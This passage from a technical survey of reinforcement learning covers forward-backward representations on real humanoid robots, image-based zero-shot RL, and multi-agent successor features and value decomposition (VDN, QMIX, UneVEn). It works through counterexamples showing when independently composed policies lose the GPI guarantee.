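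The guidance also limits Meta Motivo, which has trouble with movements unlike those in the recordings, such as moving about on the ground. It senses only its own body, so it can't find its way around a building or handle objects.

### Humanoids outside the simulator

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a real robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 motorized joints. A real robot can't measure everything that a simulator reports, so the researchers trained the policy on a short history of what the robot's sensors would show, while F and B still saw the full state. The robot's weight and friction also never match the simulation exactly, so they varied masses and friction during training, along with sensor noise. They also penalized movements that might damage the robot.

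These changes, which made the method fit for a real robot, reduced its performance. In simulation, the deployable model did 2.5 per cent worse at following movements, 10.7 per cent worse at reaching poses and 25.9 per cent worse on reward functions than an idealized version with full information and no variation. These figures do not compare the model with agents trained for each task.

Performance suffered most on tasks specified by rewards, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is partly because of how the code is computed. The agent averages r(x)B(x) over a sample of its training data, so different samples give different codes. For standing still, a few of these codes produced very poor behaviour.

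With a single model, the physical robot danced, walked, sat down, crouched, and got up after someone had pulled it to the ground. When the researchers added the reward for walking backwards to the reward for raising the arms, the robot walked backwards while raising its arms. The demonstrations don't establish how often the robot succeeds, since they covered a few selected tasks and Li and colleagues describe them as qualitative.

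Changing the code can also help the robot adapt to new conditions. With an extra 4 kilograms on its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds. The researchers then searched for a better code by trial and error, without changing the networks, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. This is no longer zero-shot, but it only requires searching over a short list of numbers rather than relearning a policy.

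### When some rewards are known in advance

Many practical problems lie between the two extremes. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the idea of coverage sets originated, the designer knows the objectives but not their weights. A method that prepares for every possible reward should handle this case easily.

Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) found in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary forward-backward training did poorly against methods designed for several objectives. The random codes it trains on mostly represent rewards that no user would choose, so the agent spends its time exploring the wrong places.

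Chen and colleagues instead train on the codes of weighted objectives, computing each code from a small random batch of data. With two objectives, the exact codes all lie in one plane, however many numbers each code contains, and early in training, when B is still poor, that plane may be the wrong one. Codes computed from small batches scatter around the exact ones, so the agent trains on rewards that resemble the real ones without being limited to them. An additional loss makes the values agree with the rewards that the agent observes.

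The researchers compared their agent with methods including optimistic linear support and two others that use GPI. The tests used simulated bodies that walked, hopped or ran, with up to five objectives. After 3 million steps, the new agent was the best or close to the best on every task. Its performance barely fell when it trained with only one preference for each objective and one that weighted them all equally, while the performance of the two strongest competitors dropped noticeably.

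In another test, the researchers trained the agent to control a hopping robot with two objectives, then added rewards for jump height and vertical speed. The agent could pursue the new rewards without retraining. An agent using successor features for only the original two objectives could not, because no weighted combination of those objectives gives the new rewards.

This agent does see rewards during training, so its success is little evidence about learning without any knowledge of the later tasks. It shows that even partial knowledge of those tasks is worth using. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) also studies how to choose training tasks, for agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

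### Learning from images

An agent that sees only images must learn what to look at as well as what to forecast. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, train one network to describe the present state and another to produce the features. A predictor P then learns to make this difference small:

P(s, a, z) − φ(s′) − γP(s′, π_z(s′), z)

Setting the temporal-difference error to zero gives the Bellman equation for successor features, except that the agent is also learning the features φ. Barreto and colleagues found in 2018 that learning both at once was unstable, and it can also cause the features to collapse. Bagatella and colleagues use slowly updated copies of the networks as targets and penalize features that duplicate one another. For a simplified version with linear predictors, they prove that the features don't collapse if they start from suitable values.

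*TD-JEPA* matched or beat earlier methods across 65 tasks and 13 datasets, with its clearest advantage on images. That advantage may depend on the implementation. Zheng and colleagues found the published results on these benchmarks inconsistent, so they reimplemented all the methods. In their two image-based domains, *TD-JEPA* scored 13 and 11, compared with 12 and 13 for ordinary forward-backward training and 14 and 16 for their own method. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) is an attempt to improve *TD-JEPA* with sparse codes, in which most of the numbers are zero.

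In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked why methods that work well with joint positions do much worse with images. They found that the image-processing network often attends to parts of the image that are irrelevant to the movement. In one test with HILP, the agent still estimated immediate reward well but not long-term value, so the problem was in the successor features rather than the features themselves.

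They train the image network separately to predict its own code for the next image and to infer which action led from one image to the next. It must also do both from a masked image that keeps only the pixels with the greatest effect on the estimated value. A more flexible policy network then learns several ways of acting for each code. The table gives average returns over four tasks per body and four datasets. The maximum return is about 1,000 for the first three bodies.

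| Body | Forward-backward | HILP | Best of five other methods | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 115 | 238 | 401 | 453 |
| Quadruped | 183 | 232 | 266 | 355 |
| Cheetah | 184 | 454 | 303 | 543 |
| Jaco robot arm | 40 | 32 | 32 | 41 |

The strong competitor on Walker learned its features by predicting the next state, which is consistent with the explanation that an image network needs to learn about movement. Forward-backward representations, which did best in the 2022 comparison, performed nearly as well as the best method only on the robot arm.

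Sun and colleagues tested their method on one set of records, removing each part in turn. For Walker, the full method scored 439, against 345 without the separate image training and 396 without the new policy network. For Cheetah, neither part made any real difference, since the full method scored 602 and HILP already scored 599 on those records.

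## Theory for many agents: the size of the joint problem

The GPI theorem still holds for a team if one central controller chooses every agent's action. Its proof makes no assumption about what an action is, so a joint action can take the place of a single agent's action, and a joint policy can take the place of a stored policy. Zhao and Li use this argument to extend the guarantee to teams. In each state, the controller takes

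the joint action a that maximizes maxₖ ψᵏ(s, a)·w

where ψᵏ holds the successor features of stored joint policy k. If these forecasts are exact, the team earns at least as much as it would with any stored joint policy. This rule is joint GPI.

The guarantee also covers tasks in which agents have different weights. The controller can put all the agents' features into one list and all their weights into another, so the team's value is again a single weighted sum.

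### Why one controller is impractical

The joint problem is difficult because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose each agent has five actions and four stored policies, and may follow any of its own policies. Each agent then has 5 × 4 = 20 action-policy pairs, and a team of n agents has 20ⁿ combinations of these pairs. If each agent scored only its own pairs, the team would need 20n scores.

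| Agents | Joint actions | Policy combinations | Pairs for joint GPI | Scores if agents choose separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 16 | 400 | 40 |
| 3 | 125 | 64 | 8,000 | 60 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 1,024 | 3.2 million | 100 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1.0 million | 10 trillion | 200 |

These numbers are for a single decision in a single state. A controller could reduce the count to 12,500 pairs for five agents by storing only four joint policies for the whole team. But it would then have no forecast for a team in which one agent follows its policy for speed and another its policy for safety. Successor features are specific to one joint policy, so each of the 1,024 combinations needs its own.

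In a grid world with five actions per agent, Zhao and Li ran joint GPI only with teams of two and three, because they could not enumerate larger joint action spaces. Four agents have 625 joint actions, which a computer can score quickly. The greater difficulty is probably learning an accurate forecast for each joint action in every state.

Central learning can also fail with only two agents. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe a "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Suppose two football players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better scorer. When the weaker player shoots, the team usually does worse, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and stops improving.

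If each agent learns entirely by itself from the team's reward, its teammates keep changing as they learn, and it may get credit for things they did. Researchers use centralized training with decentralized execution to reduce both problems.

### Splitting the team's value

Value decomposition writes the team's value in terms of one number per agent. Sunehag and colleagues' value decomposition networks (VDN) use a sum:

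Q_tot(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is agent i's own history of observations and actions. During training, the algorithm compares the sum with the team's reward and adjusts all the agents' networks to reduce the error. Afterwards, each agent keeps its own network and takes the action with the highest Qᵢ. This gives the joint action with the highest sum, because each agent's action affects only one term.

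*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) points out that each term Qᵢ can be any number that makes the sum correct, and is not an estimate of any particular return.

VDN's sum of per-agent values usually only approximates the team's value. If the team's reward is a sum of individual rewards, the team's value splits exactly into one expected return per agent. But each agent's return can depend on what every agent does, and VDN replaces it with a number that depends only on that agent's history and action.

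*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show how this can go wrong. Agent 1 first chooses one of two rooms. In the first room, the team earns 7 whatever the agents do. In the second, each agent chooses A or B, and the team earns 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best plan is for agent 1 to choose the second room and for both agents to choose B.

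No sum of one value per agent fits the payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8 exactly. If all four joint actions are equally common in the data, the closest sum gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. This still ranks the joint actions correctly, so the agents would choose the best one inside the second room. But agent 1 compares the 6.5 estimated for that room with 7 for the first room, and enters the first. When Rashid and colleagues trained VDN on this game, the team earned 7.

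Their own method, QMIX, earned 8. It replaces the sum with a neural network that mixes the agents' values and must satisfy

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. QMIX ensures this by keeping the weights of the mixing network non-negative. A second network sets those weights from the full state, which is available during training. Each agent can still maximize its own value separately, so the time to find the best joint action grows in proportion to the number of agents.

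QMIX can't represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. For example, if the payoff when both agents choose A in the second room were 2 instead of 0, an agent should choose A when its partner chooses A and B when its partner chooses B, so no single ranking of A and B would be right in both cases.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named the condition that all these methods need. Under the Individual-Global-Max condition, the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action:

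the a that maximizes Q_tot(h, a) = (the a₁ that maximizes Q₁, …, the aₙ that maximizes Qₙ)

A sum or a monotone mix satisfies this, but Son and colleagues point out that both are more restrictive than necessary. If every agent sees the full state and there is a single best joint action, suitable values always exist, because each agent could assign 1 to its part of that joint action and 0 to its other actions. Such values are difficult to learn without already knowing the best joint action.

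### Successor features for each agent

*UneVEn* (Gupta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) combines VDN with the universal successor features of Borsa and colleagues to form Multi-Agent Universal Successor Features. The team shares one task w, and the features φ(s, a) depend on the joint action.

Each agent has a forecast ψᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ, zᵢ), a list with one number per feature. It depends on the agent's own history, its own action and its policy code zᵢ, which is again a list of task weights. The team's forecast is the sum

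ψ_tot(h, a, z) = ψ₁(h₁, a₁, z₁) + … + ψₙ(hₙ, aₙ, zₙ)

The codes z₁, …, zₙ may all be different, so this one formula covers every combination of policies. Multiplying it by w gives the team's value, which is also a sum over agents:

Q_tot(h, a, z, w) = ψ₁(h₁, a₁, z₁)·w + … + ψₙ(hₙ, aₙ, zₙ)·w

Training reduces the squared length of the team's temporal difference error:

‖ φ(s, a) + γψ_tot(h′, a′, z) − ψ_tot(h, a, z) ‖²

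In the next joint action a′, each agent takes the action that maximizes ψᵢ(h′ᵢ, a′ᵢ, zᵢ)·zᵢ. The learning rule is the same as for a single agent, except that the team's total replaces one agent's forecast, and it doesn't require a record of which agent produced which feature.

On a new task w, each agent applies GPI to its own policies without consulting the others, a rule known as independent composition. Agent i takes

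the action aᵢ that maximizes max over zᵢ of ψᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ, zᵢ)·w

Gupta and colleagues show that these separate choices maximize Q_tot over all joint actions and all combinations of policies. Agent i's action and code appear only in the i-th term of the sum, so the total can't exceed the sum of the terms' separate maxima. The agents reach this bound when each picks the action and code that maximize its own term. With five agents, computing 100 scores therefore gives the same answer as searching all 3.2 million pairs.

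### What the sum leaves out

This proof is exact for the factored model, but the model may not describe the team accurately. Each ψᵢ depends on agent i's code and not on its teammates' codes, even though their policies can affect what agent i achieves.

For example, suppose two robots have to leave a building before an alarm sounds. Each robot has one policy for going to the left door and one for going to the right door, and only one robot can get through each door in time. The feature counts the robots that get out. The correct forecast is 2 if the robots use different doors and 1 if they use the same door.

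No sum of one number per robot can represent this. In any such sum, the forecasts for left-left and right-right add up to the same total as those for left-right and right-left, but the correct totals are 2 and 4. The closest sum predicts 1.5 for every combination, so neither robot has a reason to prefer either door, and both may go left.

The GPI theorem for estimated values still applies, because independent composition is the same as joint GPI on the model's estimates. If every agent sees the full state, the team falls short of its best stored combination by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in Q_tot over all states, joint actions and policy combinations. In the robot example ε is at least 0.5, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the bound is at least 10, even though at most two robots can get out. More training can't remove this error, because it comes from the form of the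 model.

Training adds another problem. Gupta and colleagues define the loss for any combination of codes, but their algorithm uses it only when every agent has the same code. With four codes and five agents, it fits only 4 of the 1,024 combinations that independent composition relies on.

This can change which actions the agents choose. Suppose two agents have identical scores on a new task:

| Code | Action L | Action R |
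|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 2 |

Both agents choose L, for a total of 6. Adding 5 to both of agent 1's scores under code y and subtracting 5 from both of agent 2's leaves the total unchanged whenever both agents have code y, so the training loss is the same for both versions. But agent 1's highest score is now 7, for action R, while agent 2 still chooses L. That pair of actions is worth 4 if both agents then follow x and 2 if both follow y, which is less than the 6 they would get by both choosing L.

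The agents in Gupta and colleagues' system share one set of network weights, which makes such a lopsided shift less likely, but it could still occur because the agents have different observations. Adding GPI either helped or made little difference in their experiments, so the problem may be mild in practice.

### Why the method does not extend to QMIX

Gupta and colleagues note that their derivation depends on the sum and can't be applied directly to QMIX. Maximizing each agent's value separately would still work, since a monotone mix is also highest when every agent's value is highest. The obstacle is that successor features must give the right value for *any* weights.

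Suppose the team's forecast for each feature is the square root of the agents' total. Agent 1 can contribute (4, 0) or (0, 3), its teammate contributes (5, 0), and both features have a weight of 1. Agent 1 prefers (4, 0) because its own score is 4 rather than 3. But the team's value is √9 + √0 = 3 with (4, 0) and √5 + √3, or about 4, with (0, 3). The mix is monotone in each feature, yet the action with the highest weighted score for the agent is no longer the best one for the team.

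Mixing the agents' values after multiplying by the weights would avoid this. But the team's value would no longer be a weighted sum of stored feature forecasts, so the agents could not evaluate an old policy on a new task by changing w. Gupta and colleagues suggest that universal value functions could be combined with QMIX, but this would mean giving up GPI.

### How a good joint action comes to look bad

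Value decomposition can also lead a team away from the best joint action during learning. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents stand next to their prey. Each can move left, move right or try to catch it. The team earns r if both try to catch it and loses p if only one does, and either outcome ends the episode. If both move, the team earns nothing and the game continues.

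| | Partner catches | Partner moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent catches | r | −p |
| Agent moves | −p | 0 |

Let π be the probability that the partner tries to catch. Under VDN, the value of an agent's action is its average result over the partner's actions, minus an amount that is the same for all of the agent's actions. To compare catching with moving, the agent therefore needs only the averages:

catching: rπ − p(1 − π)

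moving: −pπ + (1 − π)γV

Here V is the estimated value of continuing after both agents move. Catching looks worse than moving when

rπ − p(1 − π) < −pπ + (1 − π)γV

Moving the terms with p to the right and dividing by π gives

r < p(1/π − 2) + c, where c = γV(1 − π)/π

At the start of training the value estimates are close to zero, so c is about zero. The agents choose among three actions at random, so π = 1/3, and catching looks worse than moving whenever p is greater than r. With r = 1 and p = 1.2, catching averages −0.47 and moving averages −0.40. Both agents learn to move, although catching together is the best outcome.

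This is relative overgeneralization, in which an agent undervalues an action that is good only with the right partner because it averages over everything the partner might do. The error also reinforces itself, because π falls as the agents try to catch less often. At π = 0.1 the condition becomes r < 8p, so a penalty just over an eighth of the reward is enough to keep them from catching.

If the partner catches more often, the agents can tolerate larger penalties:

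| Partner's chance of catching | Catching looks worse if (with c = 0) |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | p > r |
| 3/8 | p > 1.5r |
| 3/7 | p > 3r |
| 1/2 | never |

At π = 1/2, the agent is equally likely to incur the penalty whether it catches or moves, so p does not affect its choice. Above 1/2, a larger penalty makes catching more attractive, because an agent that moves will usually leave its partner to catch alone.

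These thresholds describe averages at the start of training in a very simple game. In a larger game, where at least three of eight agents must catch at the same time, Gupta and colleagues found that VDN began to fail at a penalty between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the reward.

### Better mixing or better exploration

One response is to use a less restrictive mixing rule. QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value alongside a sum of the agents' individual values, and trains the sum to have the same best joint action. Enforcing this exactly requires checking every joint action, so Son and colleagues use an approximation. Rashid and colleagues found that the approximate version performed poorly in battles from the video game *StarCraft II*.

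Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* why more flexible rules can still fail. They call a joint action a stable point if training that starts from it stays there. QPLEX, a successor to QMIX with a more expressive mixing rule, can have several suboptimal stable points. They also found a game in which the best joint action is not stable under WQMIX, which gives more weight to joint actions that seem better than the current choice.

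Their remedy is to learn in rounds. Each round counts only the payoff above what the previous round's choice earned and treats anything lower as zero. Suppose the first round of the catch game settles on moving, which earns 0. The payoffs in the second round are then r for catching together and 0 for everything else, so the penalty disappears and catching looks better for any π above zero.

In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) question whether agents need special mixing rules or special exploration. Their version of QMIX, which drops the monotonicity constraint and lets the agents choose mostly greedy actions, found the best joint action in their matrix games. They also offer a proof that any solution that fits all payoffs exactly but violates the Individual-Global-Max condition is an unstable saddle point.

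That proof can't be right as stated. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, so it is never negative, and any solution with zero loss is a minimum rather than a saddle point. The experiments are still evidence that mostly greedy exploration can work without the constraint, but they don't show that it always will.

### Using easier tasks to escape

Gupta and colleagues keep VDN's sum but change the agents' experience by having them practise related tasks. In the catch game, the two features count joint catches and lone attempts, and each task weights them by (r, −p). The agents can't at first learn the target task (1, −1.2), but they can learn a nearby task such as (1.1, −0.9), where the penalty is smaller than the reward. The best joint action is the same in both tasks. Practising the easier task therefore makes both agents try to catch more often, which they need to do to learn the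 harder one.

Their algorithm, Universal Value Exploration (UneVEn), does this automatically. At the start of each episode, it draws a few related tasks (six in most of the experiments) from a normal distribution centred on the target weights. The agents train their successor features on the same data for the target task and all the related ones.

While the agents explore, they choose actions for the target task only part of the time. The probability of doing so starts at 0.3 and rises to 1 over 250,000 to 500,000 steps. For the rest of the time, they use one of two schemes:

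- In the uniform scheme, the team picks one related task at random and applies GPI to it for the whole episode.
- In the greedy scheme, each agent considers all the sampled tasks k and all the codes z at every step, and takes the action with the highest ψᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ, z)·k.

Under both schemes, the agents also take some completely random actions, as in ordinary Q-learning.

The greedy scheme favours tasks that the agents have already solved, because those have higher values. In the catch game, this raises π above 1/3. Once π reaches 3/8, catching looks better on every task with a penalty below 1.5 times the reward, including the target. The agents then have a reason to catch on the target task too, which keeps π high after the related tasks are phased out. For targets with harsher penalties, the process can continue in steps, with each newly solved group of tasks making slightly harder ones learnable.

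The uniform scheme is less reliable because it sometimes picks a task that is harder than the target, and practising that task can make learning worse. The greedy scheme is biased toward tasks whose weights give large rewards and small penalties, since these can have high values whether or not the agents have solved them. This does no harm in the catch game, where such weights also make a task easier, but they may not do so in other environments.

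UneVEn also needs a task distribution wide enough to include some tasks without the trap, and the best joint actions in those tasks must match the target task's in at least some states. The designers must supply the features and the target weights, and each agent must learn one forecast per feature for every action, whereas VDN learns only one value per action. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method less practical when there are many features.

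## Theory for many agents: when recombining policies loses the guarantee

According to Zhao and Li, a team that uses independent composition is not guaranteed to do at least as well as every stored policy, even if each agent's reward depends only on its own actions.

In their version, agent i has its own features and weights. For each stored joint policy k, it keeps the forecast

ψᵢᵏ(s, aᵢ) = the expected discounted features of agent i if it takes aᵢ now, its teammates act as k prescribes, and the whole team follows k afterwards

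On a new task, agent i takes the action that maximizes maxₖ ψᵢᵏ(s, aᵢ)·wᵢ. Each agent predicts its own return, whereas in Gupta and colleagues' method the agents' terms only have to add up to the team's total.

### Two premises that a team breaks

The GPI theorem assumes that a single decision maker compares all the available actions and that the dynamics have not changed since the agent learned its forecasts. In a team under independent composition, each agent chooses only its own part of the joint action. Its teammates are part of its environment, so the dynamics it faces change whenever they switch policies.

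Zhao and Li replace each premise with one requirement. The first, alignment, is the Individual-Global-Max condition applied at transfer. It requires the best joint actions to be exactly the combinations of each agent's own best actions. The two robots that have to leave by different doors violate it. Left-right and right-left are both best, so both doors must count as best actions for each robot, but the combinations then include left-left, which is not a best joint action. Alignment always holds in a state with only one best joint action.

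The other requirement, validity, is that the stored forecasts are still correct after the team has recombined its policies. A stale value is a forecast that is wrong because the teammates no longer act as they did when the agent learned it. In *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2025) had already pointed out this problem for a single learner that joins unfamiliar teammates. They note that to restore the guarantee, the learner would have to evaluate every stored policy again with the new team, which takes many samples.

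If both requirements hold, the agents' separate choices amount to joint GPI with correct values, so the team inherits the guarantee.

### A team that does worse than its best stored policy

Zhao and Li prove by example that the guarantee can fail. Their example has two agents and two stages, without discounting. Both agents have weights (9, 8). At the start, each chooses action 0 or 1. If they choose the same number, the team moves to a state called "match" here. Otherwise, it moves to "mismatch". Each agent then chooses 0 or 1 again and the episode ends. The table gives the features of each action, followed by the reward.

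| State | Action | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | (1, 3): 33 | (0, 7): 56 |
| Start | 1 | (0, 6): 48 | (6, 5): 94 |
| Match | 0 | (4, 0): 36 | (7, 7): 119 |
| Match | 1 | (4, 3): 60 | (4, 6): 84 |
| Mismatch | 0 | (5, 7): 101 | (3, 4): 59 |
| Mismatch | 1 | (3, 0): 27 | (2, 2): 34 |

An agent's reward never depends directly on what its teammate does. The agents affect each other only through the state they reach together.

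The library has two joint policies. Both begin with agent 1 choosing 0 and agent 2 choosing 1, written (0, 1), which leads to the mismatch state. Policy A then plays (0, 0) in either state, so the team earns 33 + 94 + 101 + 59 = 287. Policy B plays (1, 0) in mismatch and would play (0, 1) in match, so the team earns 33 + 94 + 27 + 59 = 213.

At the start, the agents have these forecasts of their own rewards:

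| Agent and first action | If the team follows A | If the team follows B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes 0 | 134 | 60 |
| Agent 1 takes 1 | 84 | 84 |
| Agent 2 takes 0 | 175 | 140 |
| Agent 2 takes 1 | 153 | 153 |

Agent 1's highest score is 134, for action 0. That score is based on agent 2 taking action 1, as it does in both stored policies, so that the team reaches mismatch and agent 1 collects 33 + 101. But agent 2's highest score, 175, is also for action 0, so both agents take 0 and the team reaches match. Agent 1 can collect at most 60 there, and it ends up with 33 + 60 = 93 instead of 134. Agent 2 gets the full 175 because its score was based on agent 1 taking action 0. The team earns 268, 19 less than under policy A.

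Joint GPI avoids this with the same library. It scores whole joint actions. Taking (1, 1) and then following policy A is worth 48 + 94 + 36 + 119 = 297, more than any other joint action. In match, it compares the joint actions again and chooses (1, 0), which yields 179 instead of policy A's 155. The team earns 321 in total, the most any joint policy can earn in this example.

Zhao and Li write in their abstract that independent composition can be "strictly worse than every policy in the library". The example doesn't show this, because the team earns 268, more than policy B's 213. Their formal statement, which compares the team with the best stored policy, is correct. The abstract's claim would hold if the library contained only policy A, since the agents would make the same choices and still earn 268.

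Stale values don't always hurt the team. In a companion example with three stored policies, the best stored policy earns 4.2, independent composition earns 6.2 and joint GPI earns 6.6. One agent's forecast is again wrong, but the team still does better than it would with any stored policy.

### Correcting the stale value is not enough

Zhao and Li attribute the failure to agent 1's stale value. But even if agent 1 knew that agent 2 would take 0, it would take 1 itself, collect 48 + 101 = 149, and leave the team with only 264. The next table shows the result of each pair of first actions if both agents then choose their best second action.

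| First actions | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 93 | 175 | 268 |
| (0, 1) | 134 | 153 | 287 |
| (1, 0) | 149 | 115 | 264 |
| (1, 1) | 108 | 213 | 321 |

Agent 1 collects more reward if the two numbers differ, and agent 2 collects more if they are the same, so whatever pair they choose, one of them would gain by switching. Better forecasts of the teammate's behaviour would therefore not lead them to a stable pair as long as each agent scores only its own reward. When agent 2 switches from 1 to 0, for example, it gains 22 and agent 1 loses 41, but agent 2's score doesn't include that loss.

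Zhao and Li's proof that the two requirements are sufficient excludes such cases, because it takes validity to mean that the agents' scores add up to the team's true value. In the example, the scores for taking joint action (0, 0) and then following policy A add up to 134 + 175 = 309, but the team would earn 244. The sums are right for every joint action only if no agent's choice changes how much its teammates gain or lose by theirs. This condition is much stronger than the word "valid" suggests, and most real teams will not meet it exactly.

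### Switching together

In each state, synchronized composition selects the stored joint policy with the highest value on the new task, and the team plays that policy's joint action. The team can switch policies from one state to the next, but all the agents switch together.

The proof that this is safe is close to the one for GPI. Let Vᵏ(s) be the team's value under stored joint policy k, and let M(s) be the highest of these values. Suppose policy k is the best in state s. If the team takes k's joint action once and then commits itself to whichever stored policy is best in the next state, its expected return is

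E[ r + γM(s′) ] ≥ E[ r + γVᵏ(s′) ] = Vᵏ(s) = M(s)

Choosing again after one step therefore can't reduce the team's return below M(s). The same reasoning applies to every later step, so a team that always chooses again earns at least M(s) from every state s.

Zhao and Li call the rule "unconditionally safe" because the proof doesn't require the reward or the dynamics to separate by agent. The proof does assume that the values are correct. If each value may be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), as it does for ordinary GPI. ε can be large when the features can't express the reward, for example when the reward penalizes collisions but no feature counts them.

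In the counterexample, synchronized composition follows policy A and earns 287. It never finds (1, 1), because neither stored policy plays it at the start.

The drawback of this restriction is clearest when agents have different goals. Suppose two agents each have their own copy of the apples-and-berries example. The library contains two joint policies, one in which both agents follow the apple policy and one in which both follow the berry policy. On the new task, only apples count for agent 1 and only berries count for agent 2.

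| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the apple policy | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Both follow the berry policy | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Synchronized composition | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Independent composition | 3.5 | 4 | 7.5 |

Synchronized composition is still safe here, since 4 is no worse than what the best stored policy achieves. But it leaves one agent working entirely on the wrong goal. Storing a joint policy for every combination of goals would solve this, but the library would grow exponentially with the number of agents.

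### Choosing one agent at a time

Of the two decentralized rules Zhao and Li compare, only synchronized composition is unconditionally safe. They describe it as the only fixed rule with this property, but an older method is also safe and is less rigid. In *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019), the agents revise a known joint policy one after another. The first agent picks its best action assuming the others will follow the known policy. Each later agent learns the earlier choices before making its own. Every agent scores its options by the team's total, not its own share.

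Without this order, a team whose members all improve at once can do worse than its stored policy. In Bertsekas's example, two agents choose between 0 and 1. The team's cost is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if they choose differently. The stored policy is for both to choose 0. If each agent assumes that the other will keep choosing 0, both switch to 1 and the cost doubles. If agent 2 first learns that agent 1 has switched, it stays at 0 and the cost falls to 0. This example was published seven years before Zhao and Li's paper, which adds that the same failure can happen even when rewards are fully separate.

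Emanuelsson, Penacho Riveiros and colleagues (2022), in *Multiagent Rollout with Reshuffling for Warehouse Robots Path Planning*, describe an extension of their method to several known policies and say that the resulting policy is at least as good as each of them. This follows from the same argument as before if, in each state, the team starts with the joint action of the stored policy that is best there, and each agent then changes its part only if that raises the highest value any stored policy gives to the joint action. This value starts at M(s) or above and never falls.

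In the counterexample, the team begins with (0, 1), worth 287. Agent 1 switches to action 1 because (1, 1) is worth 297. Agent 2 keeps its action because switching would lead to (1, 0), worth 264. In match, agent 1 switches once more and the team earns 321, the same as joint GPI.

With five agents, five actions and four stored joint policies, this takes 100 scores per decision, compared with 12,500 for joint GPI. However, each score is still a value for a whole joint action, so a team that uses successor features would have to learn forecasts for joint actions, which is much harder than learning one forecast per agent. Emanuelsson and colleagues avoid learning these forecasts by simulating what would happen in a warehouse with up to 200 robots. Each agent must also see the current state and know what the agents before it have chosen.

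The method can also get stuck where joint GPI would not. If no agent can improve the team's value by changing its action alone, the agents keep their actions, even if two of them could improve it by changing together. In the prey game, two agents that both move away get stuck, because an agent that tries to catch the prey alone only incurs the penalty.

### When each agent has its own problem

Independent composition is safe when the agents don't affect one another at all. For the dynamics, the condition is transition independence, which *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) defines for teams whose state divides into one part per agent:

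p(s′ | s, a) = p₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × p₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) × … × pₙ(sₙ′ | sₙ, aₙ)

Each agent's next local state then depends only on its current local state and its own action. The rewards must separate in the same way, so that φᵢ depends only on sᵢ and aᵢ. Each agent's stored policies must also depend only on its own local state. If agent 1's policy is to turn left whenever agent 2 is nearby, agent 1's forecast again depends on agent 2's movements, even though agent 2 can't directly change agent 1's local state.

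When all three conditions hold, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and Barreto and colleagues' theorem applies to each of them. Let Vᵢᵏ be agent i's value under stored joint policy k. Independent composition gives agent i at least maxₖ Vᵢᵏ, so the team as a whole earns at least

Σᵢ maxₖ Vᵢᵏ ≥ maxₖ Σᵢ Vᵢᵏ

The right side is the value of the best stored joint policy. The left side is usually larger because each agent can use a different policy. In the apples-and-berries task with different goals, the left side is 3.5 + 4 = 7.5 and the right side is 4. The penalties for errors also add up across agents, so if every agent's values may be wrong by up to ε, the team of n agents can fall short by up to 2nε/(1 − γ).

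Zhao and Li reach a similar result but also require the supermodularity condition described below. The sum shows that this condition is unnecessary for safety. They also write that each agent's forecast doesn't depend on the stored policy k, which can't be right, since the apple and berry policies have different successor features. The forecast doesn't depend on the *teammates'* part of k, which is enough for the argument.

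Separate dynamics are not enough to preserve the guarantee. Bertsekas's example has only one state, so no agent can affect another's transitions, yet the team still does worse than its stored policy because the cost depends on both agents' choices. *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions* makes the related point that the optimal value in its authors' 2015 model, which has separate transitions but some shared rewards, can't in general be a sum of independent local values.

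### Actions that reinforce each other

Zhao and Li propose a condition for cases where rewards are not separate. Suppose every agent has two actions, labelled 0 and 1, and let g(a) be the highest value that any stored joint policy gives to joint action a in the current state. For two agents, g is supermodular if

g(1, 1) + g(0, 0) ≥ g(1, 0) + g(0, 1)

This means that an agent gains at least as much by switching from 0 to 1 when its teammate has also switched. Two people carrying a heavy table are an example, because lifting one end is more useful if somebody lifts the other. For larger teams, the general condition is

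g(a ∨ b) + g(a ∧ b) ≥ g(a) + g(b) for all joint actions a and b

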